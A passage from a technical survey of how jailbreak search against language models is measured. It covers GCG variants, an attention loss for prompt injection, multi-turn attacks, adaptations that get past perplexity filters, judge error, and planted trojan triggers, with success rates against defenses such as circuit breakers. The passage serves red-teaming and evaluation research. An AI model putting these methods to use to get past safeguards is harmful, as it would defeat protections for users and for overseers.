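If the judge's estimates are accurate, this expected value is p(x), and the objective gap disappears. The difficulty is that sampling an answer involves discrete choices, so we can't compute the gradient by working backward through the answer to the prompt. REINFORCE, a standard technique from reinforcement learning, avoids this with the identity

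gradient of E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · gradient of log P(y | x)].

The right-hand side requires only the judge's score for each answer and the gradient of that answer's log-probability, which GCG can already compute.

Averaging over all possible answers is infeasible, so Geisler and colleagues use up to four: the usual target phrase, a random sample, the greedy answer, and the most likely harmful answer seen so far. They weight each answer by its score minus the average score of the others. For example, if the scores are 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.87, −0.20, −0.33 and −0.33. The search then favors prompts that make the harmful answer more likely and the other three less likely. Ordinary GCG is the special case in which the only answer is the target phrase and its score is always 1.

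They tested the new objective on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark that supplies harmful requests and a judge model. Besides GCG, they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which optimizes a continuous version of the prompt and converts it back to tokens. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | GCG, opening phrase | GCG, judged harm | PGD, opening phrase | PGD, judged harm |
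|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

A search that optimizes a judge's score may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and the GCG version used the same judge for the search and the final scoring. The PGD version used a different judge during the search and still gained between 5 and 30 points, so exploiting one judge's mistakes is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

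Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the new objective's advantage either. Each step takes longer because the search has to generate and judge answers, but on Llama 3 8B the new objective still beat ordinary GCG at most running times, even though Geisler and colleagues let GCG run for 5,000 steps. They also tried replacing the gradient's shortlist with random swaps while keeping the new objective for choosing the best candidate, and this version still beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This fits Pandya and colleagues' finding that random swaps did about as well as guided ones. How the search scores candidates may matter more than how it proposes them.

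The relative difference was largest against circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 23%. Geisler and colleagues also report a 50% success rate, but they counted only requests for which earlier attacks on the undefended model had succeeded, and they gave the search harmful answers from those attacks.

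*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* instead adds a term to GCG's loss that targets the model's refusal mechanism. It reports that the attack's success rate rose from 2.5% to 96% against the same defense and from 2% to over 56% on Llama 3. Ordinary GCG reached 35% on Llama 3 in Geisler and colleagues' tests, far above the 2% here, so rates from the two papers are not directly comparable. Within each paper, however, changing the loss uncovered many jailbreaks that ordinary GCG had missed.

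None of these gains exactly measures the objective gap, p(A) − p(B), because no search is known to have found either A or B. Geisler and colleagues also scored only the greedy answer to each prompt, so their rates do not measure harm probability.

### A better guide to the same goal

Changing the loss can help even when the opening phrase is exactly what the attacker wants. In the prompt-injection tests on SecAlign, an attack succeeds if the answer opens with a chosen word, so there is almost no gap between the usual surrogate loss and the attacker's goal. Pandya and colleagues still found more attacks by starting the search with a different loss.

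Their loss uses attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. A model has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For one head, the loss is

1 − (total weight on the tokens of the hidden instruction).

The attention loss is zero when the head attends only to the attacker's instruction. Pandya and colleagues sum this loss over the heads, giving more weight to those whose attention most affects the target's probability and dropping the bottom 75%. The search minimizes the attention loss first, then finishes with ordinary GCG.

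They ran both methods on 40 tasks with the same number of steps and candidates. The original SecAlign evaluation allowed the attacker 20 free tokens after the hidden instruction. Pandya and colleagues also tried adding 5, 10 or 15 tokens in front of it:

| Free tokens | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, attention first | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, attention first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
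| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

With 20 tokens, the attention loss increased the number of successful tasks from 13 to 30 on Mistral. The increase on Llama 3, from 5 to 8, could easily be chance. Since both methods pursue the same final goal, these improvements mostly reflect a smaller search gap.

Comparing GCG at 20 tokens with the attention method at 35 would mix the effect of the new loss with the effect of a larger prompt set. Enlarging the set without changing the loss raised GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 45% on Llama 3 and from 32.5% to 70% on Mistral. Fifteen extra tokens multiply the number of possible prompts by about 10^75, yet GCG found more successful attacks with the same number of evaluations. The added tokens must have made successful prompts easier to reach, perhaps because some tokens could now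 come before the instruction. Anyone who tested only 20-token suffixes would have missed these attacks.

### From one message to a conversation

A standard GCG run limits more than length. As Geisler and colleagues describe the attack, the suffix may contain only tokens made of ASCII characters, which excludes Chinese, Arabic and Russian script. The harmful request also keeps its original wording, and the attacker gets only one message.

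In a conversation, the attacker chooses a strategy rather than a single prompt, because each message can depend on the model's earlier answers. The worst case is then the highest chance of a harmful answer under any permitted strategy. Since sending one message and stopping is a permitted strategy, allowing more turns can raise the worst case but never lower it.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave an early indication of how much single-message tests could miss. Experienced human red-teamers attacked defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes each. Li and colleagues compared the human results with those of six automated single-message attacks, including GCG, and counted the automated attacks as successful on a request if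 any of the six worked.

| Defense | Human conversations | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training, which trains against manipulated internal activations | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer | 87.9% | 68.3% |

About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Unlike GCG, the humans had no access to the models' weights, so better access cannot explain their advantage.

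More turns cannot explain all of the difference either, because people could also reword the request, learn from the model's answers and choose among three temperatures, and they were limited by time rather than by a number of steps. Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a direct comparison of humans and algorithms, but it does show that prompts outside the automated attacks' reach were much more harmful than those the attacks found.

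*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) isolates the effect of turns better by testing the same attacks as a single message and over several turns. The average success rates were close, at 21.0% for a single message and 24.1% for several turns. But on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, every attack that worked over several turns also worked as a single message. A particular model can therefore have a large restriction gap even when the averages are similar, because some attacks work in only one of the two formats.

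One long message may give an attacker some of what a conversation does. *M2S* (2025) describes methods for rewriting human multi-turn jailbreaks as single prompts. If a rewritten attack still works, the limit that mattered was the length or style of the message, not the number of turns.

Extra turns also give an attack more chances to succeed. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated attack that adapts to the model's answers, succeeded 86% of the time within five turns but only 35% of the time in one. If five independent attempts each had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 = 88% of the time. Real attempts on the same request are not independent, because some requests are harder than others, so five single-turn attempts would probably succeed less often than that. Even so, the two percentages alone are not enough to conclude that conversation helped.

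In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks in a common framework. They fixed the number of turns, retries and sampled strategies, and used the same judges for every attack. These controls substantially changed the attacks' ranking. The researchers then combined components from two of the attacks, and the combination beat both originals on 19 of 21 models. The original attacks had missed successful conversations in the larger prompt set too.

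*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another recent benchmark, contains 10,389 multi-turn attacks. For some categories of request, models that seemed safe in single-message tests proved much more vulnerable in conversation. Song and colleagues built the benchmark from attacks that had already succeeded against a group of models, so high success rates on it partly reflect selection. This selection doesn't invalidate a lower bound on worst-case behavior, but it makes the rates a poor estimate of how often a new multi-turn attack would succeed.

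Searching a larger set of prompts does not guarantee a better result. *SRTJ* (2026), a single-message method, beat the strongest multi-turn attack in its comparison on three of four models. The worst case over conversations is still at least as high as the worst case over single messages, so on those three models the multi-turn attack fell further short of it than SRTJ did.

### Limiting the search to plausible text

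A prompt set can also exclude text that looks unnatural. GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, and an operator could block them with a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Boreiko and colleagues built such a filter from bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. They counted pairs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text, and estimated the probability of each token given the one before it. For a window of eight tokens, the perplexity is

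(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7),

where P₁ to P₇ are the probabilities of the seven pairs. A prompt passes if every window stays below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of ordinary text meets.

This limit is lenient enough that a window can pass even with one extremely rare pair. For example, if six pairs each have a probability of one in a hundred and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is 1,000. A window would fail if all seven pairs had probabilities of one in 100,000. The filter therefore removes sustained gibberish but doesn't require readable prose.

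Filtering out prompts can lower a model's worst case but never raise it, and it can lower an attack's measured success much more. The filter blocked nearly all the prompts from ordinary GCG and from PRS, a random search that places its suffix inside a longer hand-written text. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted both attacks to consider only prompts that pass the filter. Averaged over ten models, GCG's success rate recovered to 24%, compared with 28% without the filter, and PRS's to 82%, compared with 89%. Someone who tested only the unadapted attacks would have concluded that the filter stopped GCG and PRS almost completely.

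The adapted PRS also succeeded far more often than three attacks designed to write more natural text, whose success rates averaged between 10% and 19% under the same filter. Those low rates came from weak search, so they are not evidence that plausible prompts are safe.

Tightening the filter shrinks the set further. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 90% of the time with no filter and 62% with the standard one. With a stricter filter that lets through only 95% of ordinary text, it struggled to exceed 25%. The experiment can't show how much of this drop comes from a lower worst case and how much from a harder search. Boreiko and colleagues raise the same concern about filters that use a full language model to measure perplexity. PRS achieved the same 62% against such a filter but needed about 4.5 times as much computation, so a test with a fixed compute budget could make the filter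 look safer than it is.

The filter's training text also matters. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests and found that the filter, built mostly from English text, rejected 69% of them in Finnish and 29% in German, but only 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. They did not measure how models answered the translations. Still, a limit meant to exclude gibberish can also exclude ordinary language, and does so more often in some languages than in others.

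### When a narrow prompt set is the right one

A narrow prompt set can still be appropriate if it matches the restrictions on the system being tested. If an operator actually applies a perplexity filter, blocked prompts never reach the model, so the worst case for that system is the worst case over prompts that pass. Single-message tests are appropriate for a service that accepts only one message. Li and colleagues chose a chat interface because it resembles the access that an ordinary malicious user has. Boreiko and colleagues specify one message, a safety system prompt and no control over the start of the answer.

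The limit has to hold in practice, though, and anyone reporting the result has to state it. A limit of 20 tokens makes little sense for instructions hidden in a web page, so Pandya and colleagues recommend testing defenses at several lengths and reporting how quickly the success rate rises with length.

A jailbreak found in a narrow set of prompts also belongs to any larger set that includes those prompts, so the lower bound it gives on worst-case harm still holds there. An upper bound proved for the narrow set need not hold for the larger one. For example, a proof that no 20-token suffix has a harm probability above 0.05 would not limit the harm probability of a 35-token attack or a conversation.

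## When is a jailbreak a valid lower bound?

Automated search can overstate harm as well as understate it. For a lower bound to be valid, the prompt must belong to the stated prompt set, the judge must grade the answers correctly, and the tester must measure the harm probability on answers that were not used to choose the prompt.

### Is the prompt in the set?

GCG searches over tokens, but a user of a chat service types text, which a tokenizer splits into tokens. Some token sequences never result from any text. Suppose a request ends in "walk" and the search finds a suffix that begins with the token "ing". When someone types the full prompt, the tokenizer may produce the single token "walking", so the model receives a different prompt from the one the search tested. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used implementations of GCG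 often let such sequences through.

Whether an impossible sequence matters depends on the prompt set. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can feed it any tokens, but a customer of a chat service cannot. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, a stricter filter hardly changed GCG's success rate, which was 77% with it and 78% without. Changing the chat template, the formatting that software wraps around a user's message, made more difference and gave 85%, as did storing the model's weights at lower precision, which gave 71%. With only 100 requests, chance could explain part of these differences. Still, a jailbreak found under one set-up has to be tested under another before it counts as evidence about the model's behavior there.

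Such details can also make a search miss jailbreaks. Llama 2 begins every answer with a whitespace token. When Beyer and colleagues left this token out of the target string, GCG's success rate fell from 91% to 63%.

### Is the judge right?

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the standard of harm that a test is meant to apply from the judge used to approximate it. A lower bound is a claim about harm as the standard defines it, so the bound is invalid if the judge flags harmless answers.

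The cheapest judge is a list of refusal phrases. This method, often called prefix matching, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the phrases. Tan and colleagues compared it with verdicts from GPT-4o on answers to GCG prompts. They used harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, and a set of harmful coding requests:

| Model | Requests | No refusal phrase | Harmful according to GPT-4o |
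|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AdvBench | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Coding | 92.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AdvBench | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coding | 80.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | – | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Coding | – | 12.3% |

If GPT-4o's judgments were correct, at least a third of the AdvBench successes that prefix matching counted on Qwen were harmless, as were at least 42% of those on Llama. Prefix matching was useless for GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning and rarely uses the listed phrases in that reasoning.

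The discrepancy can be far larger. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data and translates the answers back into English. Phrase matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases, while a language model acting as judge counted 4. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they reviewed, 31 only translated the request. Phrase matching can also miss harm. It counted 20 successes on Vicuna for an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers, while the judge counted 22. Nguyen and colleagues did not formally validate their judge, but in their test of repeated sampling, an informal manual check found successes on about 42% of requests, fairly close to the judge's 50%.

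Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured errors in both directions. One of them labeled 1,040 answers that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B gave to GCG prompts, and found 48 harmful. They then ran eight automated judges on the same answers. These are the results for four of them:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that were harmful |
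|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 58 answers as harmful and 48 answers actually were, but only 13 answers were in both groups. The overall jailbreak success rate it gives looks reasonable because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. But a lower bound depends on whether a particular answer was harmful, and most of the answers it flagged were not. Many were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

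Which model appeared more vulnerable also depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier gave success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The human labels showed little difference, at 4.2% and 5.0%, but they came from one person, and another annotator might have labeled some answers differently. Even with a single judge, the scoring rule can change the result. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if grades of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did.

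### Errors among flagged answers

After a search, testers mostly look at answers that a judge has already flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines this situation with 6,642 answers that a classifier trained for StrongREJECT had labeled harmful. Human labelers judged only 1,437 of them, or 22%, to be harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers). The labelers counted partial compliance as harmful even when the instructions would not have worked, so their standard was not especially strict.

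Four other judges did little better than guessing on a sample of these answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Their accuracy on ordinary answers is probably much higher, because the sample excluded everything the first judge labeled safe, including plain refusals. But the judges tended to be wrong about the same answers, and sometimes all of them were wrong, so using one judge to confirm another's finding is risky. This weakens the evidence from Geisler and colleagues' experiment with a separate judge, described earlier, although it does not show that their gains were false.

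Judges' errors also vary between attacks and models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million answers from 25 models. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for some attacks and 24 for some models. They also re-examined a comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of jailbreak attempts and Claude 78.9%, a statistically significant difference. When humans checked the results, the figures were 92% and 90%, too close to tell which model was more resistant.

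False alarms are a particular problem for attacks that generate many answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, a search that produces 10,000 answers would get about ten false alarms from a model that never gives a harmful one. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

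If the rate of false alarms is known, we can correct for it. Let q be the share of a prompt's answers that the judge flags, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. Even if the judge catches every harmful answer, q is at most p + (1 − p)f, so

p ≥ (q − f)/(1 − f).

For example, if the judge flags 40% of answers (q = 0.4) and has a false-alarm rate of 10% (f = 0.1), the harm probability is at least 0.33. If the false-alarm rate is also 40%, the lower bound is zero. The bound remains valid when the judge misses harmful answers, because misses only lower q. The tester needs to estimate f on answers similar to those being judged, since a judge's error rate on ordinary text may not apply.

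### Sturdier models or weaker search?

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate could fall either because a model is safer or because its jailbreaks are harder to find. On AdvBench, Tan and colleagues found that the success rate as judged by GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 39.9% to 4.0% as the models grew. They conclude that larger models are more robust, and suggest that a larger model's surrogate loss is harder to minimize. But if that difficulty explains the whole drop, the larger models may be no safer, because just as many jailbreaks could exist and only be harder for GCG to find.

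The search was also small. Tan and colleagues used 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations per run, about a thirteenth of the standard GCG budget. The models come from three developers, so differences in safety training could matter as much as size. A longer search on GPT-OSS-20B would help separate these explanations. If the success rate rose substantially, that would mean the original search was too weak. If it stayed at 4%, that would be some evidence that the model is more robust, although a local search can also stall.

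### Why the best score is usually too high

Testers use a limited number of answers to estimate the probability that a prompt produces harm, so some estimates are too high by chance. Choosing the prompt with the highest estimate favors these overestimates, an effect called selection bias or the winner's curse.

Suppose a search tries 100 prompts, each with a 0.10 probability of producing a harmful answer, and samples ten answers to each. A typical prompt gives one harmful answer. Any given prompt has only a 1.3% chance of giving four or more, but there is a 72% chance that at least one of the 100 does. On average, the highest observed rate of harmful answers is 0.39. If the tester reported this rate as a lower bound on the worst case over these prompts, the reported bound would be almost four times the true value.

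To correct this bias, the tester can choose a prompt and then test it again on new answers. In the example, 200 new answers would contain about 20 harmful ones, for an estimate of about 0.10. The tester has to discard the original ten answers because they were used to select the prompt. Retesting several prompts and reporting the best new score would bring back some of the bias, so the tester should either retest only one prompt or require stronger evidence for each.

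*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) tests an attack that sends altered versions of a request until one gets a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 100 more answers to each successful text prompt at temperature 1, about 30% were harmful on average. The rates were 25% for images and 15% for audio. These prompts are still real jailbreaks, but an estimate based on the first harmful answer alone would have put their harm probability at 1.

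The same bias affects ordinary benchmarks when developers search for the prompt that gives the highest accuracy. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. They compared the winning prompt's score with a reference value computed by selecting prompts on some questions and scoring them on others. The winning prompt's score was higher by 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points on average, depending on the subject and the tuning method. Selection bias explains only part of this gap, because the reference also averages over several good prompts instead of taking only the best. In controlled simulations, the bias grew with the number of prompts tried.

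Standard GCG mostly avoids this problem during the search, because it compares prompts by their surrogate loss, which it computes directly from the model's probabilities. The bias arises when a tester samples answers to many of GCG's prompts and reports the most harmful one.

### What a sample proves about one prompt

Even after a proper retest, the observed rate is an estimate. The true harm probability could be somewhat lower, so a sound lower bound needs a margin for chance, which the Clopper-Pearson method (1934) calculates exactly. Suppose we sample n independent answers to one prompt and find k harmful. The lower limit is the harm probability at which the chance of seeing k or more harmful answers is α/2. The upper limit is the harm probability at which the chance of seeing k or fewer is α/2. Over repeated experiments, the interval between these limits contains the true value at least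 1 − α of the time.

If 20 of 200 answers are harmful, the 95% interval for the rate of harmful answers runs from about 0.06 to 0.15. The tester can therefore report a lower bound of 0.06 for this prompt, and for the worst case of any set of prompts that contains it.

If none of the n answers is harmful, the lower limit is zero. For the upper limit, we use the fact that a prompt with harm probability p gives n harmless answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to α/2 gives

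upper limit = 1 − (α/2)^(1/n).

If 100 answers to a prompt are all harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a harmful answer still extends up to 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or about 3.6%. This limit applies only to that prompt, so it is not an upper bound on the worst case.

### Adding up harmful branches

When harmful answers are rare, sampling usually finds none and gives a lower bound of zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can give a higher bound. The method treats all the answers to a fixed prompt as a tree. The first branches are the possible first tokens, each of these splits into the possible second tokens, and so on. The model assigns a probability to each step, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that the model follows it.

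The method explores part of the tree, stops along a path as soon as the judge labels the partial answer harmful, and adds that path's probability to a running total. Suppose it finds two harmful branches, which the model takes with probabilities 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003. The harm probability is then at least their sum, 0.0103, because no answer follows both branches and unexplored branches can only add to the total.

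Nazeri and colleagues compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless example answers, then search probable branches whose activations resemble the harmful examples first. This heuristic has no guarantee, but a poor choice of branches only makes the total smaller, so the total is still a valid lower bound if the judge is right. Because it involves no sampling, the bound then holds with certainty, unlike a Clopper-Pearson limit.

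In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of about 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no harmful answers and gave upper limits between 0.038 and 0.052, depending on the settings. The tree search gave lower bounds of up to 6 × 10⁻⁷. At that probability, about one answer in 1.7 million would be harmful, so sampling would be very unlikely to find one on this budget. But the upper limits are tens of thousands of times higher than the largest lower bound, and the bounds apply only to this prompt, at the temperature used, with only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens allowed at each step.

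The condition about the judge is also hard to meet. In this experiment, the judge checked answers against a list of three chemical names, so it would have flagged a warning that mentioned one of them. The method also assumes that a harmful answer stays harmful whatever text follows it. This is reasonable for dangerous instructions, since a later apology does not remove them, but less reasonable for a false news story that ends by saying it is a joke.

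Sampling and the answer tree both measure how harmful one given prompt is, so neither can replace the search for worse prompts.

### Are jailbroken answers as capable as normal ones?

A correct yes-or-no verdict can still exaggerate the danger if the jailbreak makes the model less competent, a loss researchers call the "jailbreak tax". *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Nikolić and colleagues, which found that complex jailbreaks reduced performance. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this still holds for stronger models.

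Researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. These questions have known answers, so they could measure competence directly. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model tested, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that encode the request in a cipher. Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and a model that misreads a question is likely to get it wrong. GCG's suffixes barely reduced performance on any of the models, probably because they leave the question in plain language. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that gets past separate safety classifiers, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%.

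The earlier finding therefore seems to apply to weaker models and more disruptive jailbreaks, and a tester can't assume that the tax will limit the harm from a capable model. The figures may slightly overstate how well an attacker would do, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting for an answer for each jailbreak and set of questions and reported the best, which introduces some selection bias.

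Multiple-choice questions are also easier than carrying out a long project. Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that required more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, several jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even for a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training.

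## How often does search miss prompts known to exist?

When a search fails, either there was nothing to find or the search missed it. Testing the search on a problem known to have a solution rules out the first explanation. In published tests of this kind, searches missed anywhere from none to all of the solutions, depending on the search method and the problem.

### Planting an answer

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed such a test for attacks on image classifiers. For each test image, they made many slightly altered copies, some well within the attacker's limit and others exactly at it. They replaced only the last layer of the defended classifier, training the new layer to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is a permitted alteration that changes the classifier's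 answer, so a successful attack must exist.

They then ran the attack from the defense's original evaluation on this modified classifier. They also tried a similar number of random alterations to check that guessing alone would not solve the problem. For 11 of 13 published defenses, the original attack failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defenses, and Zimmermann and colleagues showed that stronger attacks broke the other two.

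An attack that misses a planted weakness can't be trusted to find a natural one. Finding the planted weakness is less informative, because the attack may still miss natural ones that are harder to reach.

### Brute-force tests on GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2023 because they could not tell whether Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output, was robust or their attacks were too weak. They had tried to make chatbots produce toxic phrases by adding 30 tokens, which the attack could choose freely, after the user's question. One attack, ARCA, uses gradients to shortlist single-token swaps, as GCG does, but works through the prompt one position at a time. It succeeded 61% of the time on a LLaMA chatbot without safety training and 8% of the time on Vicuna. GBDA, a continuous method, succeeded 10% and 1% of the time, respectively.

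Carlini and colleagues built test cases on GPT-2, a model small enough for brute force. They took a short piece of text from Wikipedia, placed different token sequences in front of it, and recorded how GPT-2 continued. When there were too many sequences to try, they sampled a million. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if the preceding text opens a bracket just before the name, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. They chose as targets rare continuations like this, which only one in a million sequences produced. An attack passed if it found any sequence that produced the target, even if brute force had found a different one.

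They averaged the results over eight sets of cases, in which the attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, and then repeated the tests with more tokens than the known solution needed:

| Tokens the attacker controls | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

These are poor results even for such rare targets. A standard GCG run uses 256,000 evaluations. If one sequence in a million works, that many random guesses would find one about 23% of the time. ARCA may have used fewer evaluations, so the comparison is rough, but a search with useful guidance should do much better than guessing.

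Both attacks predate GCG, so the table shows how weak prompt search was in early 2023, not how much current methods miss. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would break safety-trained text models. Zou and colleagues soon broke Vicuna with GCG, so much of the model's apparent robustness had come from weak search.

### Recovering the exact prompt

*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test that includes GCG. They gave a model a prompt, then tested whether a search could recover the prompt from the output alone. A solution must exist, because the original prompt is one.

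The study used 10,000 prompts of one to ten random tokens for TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. Each search received the model's scores for every possible next token and tried to find a prompt that gave the same scores. The loss is the distance between the two sets of scores, so it is zero at the original prompt. In the study's tests, no other prompt brought it to zero, so there is no objective gap here, and a search that fails to recover the prompt has failed to find the global minimum.

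GCG recovered 11.8% of the prompts and ARCA 10.1%. Skapars and colleagues' own method, SODA, recovered 79.5% with a similar limit on running time. GCG could evaluate about 490,000 candidates per prompt, nearly twice as many as in a standard run, so a small budget does not explain its poor result. The prompts were also short, with half having five tokens or fewer.

SODA represents each position as a weighted mixture of all tokens and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At every step, it checks whether the tokens with the highest weights solve the problem. It also shrinks the weights slightly at each step, regularly clears the optimizer's memory of past gradients, and occasionally restarts from random weights. Removing the shrinking lowered the recovery rate from 79.5% to 20.0%, and removing the resets lowered it to 44.2%.

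When the searches received 25 tokens of output text instead of the scores, SODA recovered 3.6% of prompts and GCG 1.7%. These figures are less useful for measuring the search gap because several prompts can produce the same text. Any of them would be a success in a jailbreak test, but only the original counts as a recovery here.

Longer prompts were much harder to recover. SODA found every three-token prompt on TinyStories-33M but only 13.6% of the ten-token ones. On Qwen-2.5-3B, which has about 90 times as many parameters and a vocabulary three times as large, it found none of the 1,000 ten-token prompts.

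Exact recovery is harder than ordinary jailbreaking because only one of about 10^47 ten-token prompts counts as a success. By contrast, when GCG succeeded on a request in Liao and Sun's experiment, it generated thousands of working suffixes. But finding the single most harmful prompt could be more like exact recovery if that prompt is much more harmful than the others and nearby prompts don't help guide the search toward it.

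Skapars and colleagues also suggest using recovery rates to interpret failed searches. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, so they argue that if it fails on some output, we can be 90% confident that no four-token prompt produced it. This doesn't follow, because our confidence should also depend on how likely such a prompt was before the search. A failed search lowers a 50% chance to about 9%, but a 99% chance only to about 91%. For jailbreaks, the recovery rate would also have to come from planted prompts that are as hard to find as natural ones.

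### Planted triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behavior that someone trains a model to produce when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Whoever plants the trigger therefore knows a prompt that produces the behavior.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to find triggers planted in language models. The organizers fine-tuned Pythia models, which are openly available, to produce 100 target texts, each in response to ten different triggers. Competitors saw all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. One score, called recall, measured how closely their answers resembled the planted triggers. Another measured how closely the model's output matched the target text when the model was given those answers.

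Nobody found the planted triggers. The best recall was 0.167 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the 0.14 to 0.17 range that random sentences similar to the known triggers score because some words match by chance. That entry still scored 0.987 on producing the targets because it had found other prompts that worked.

Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won the track for the smaller model, help explain the low recall in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They started GCG at the planted triggers to see whether it would stay there. It stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the rest to prompts that made the target even more likely. A search for the lowest loss would therefore not stop at most of the planted triggers. The low recall is little evidence about the search gap, because it makes no difference to the worst case which prompt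 produces the harm.

GCG with its public code scored 0.068 for producing the targets, while the winning team's version scored 0.987. Straznickas and colleagues changed the loss to concentrate on the target's least likely tokens. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. Starting from a known trigger for an unrelated target also helped, sometimes leading to a working prompt within three steps. The organizers had trained the models to resist standard GCG, which may explain why it did so badly. But anyone who relied on standard GCG's score would have concluded that the targets were almost impossible to produce.

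Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, ran a competition that used harmful requests. They planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 7B models. Adding the trigger to any harmful request made the model comply. Twelve teams searched for triggers of 5 to 15 tokens, and a separate model scored the safety of the answers, with lower scores for more harmful ones:

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | Most harmful submission |
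|---|---|---|---|
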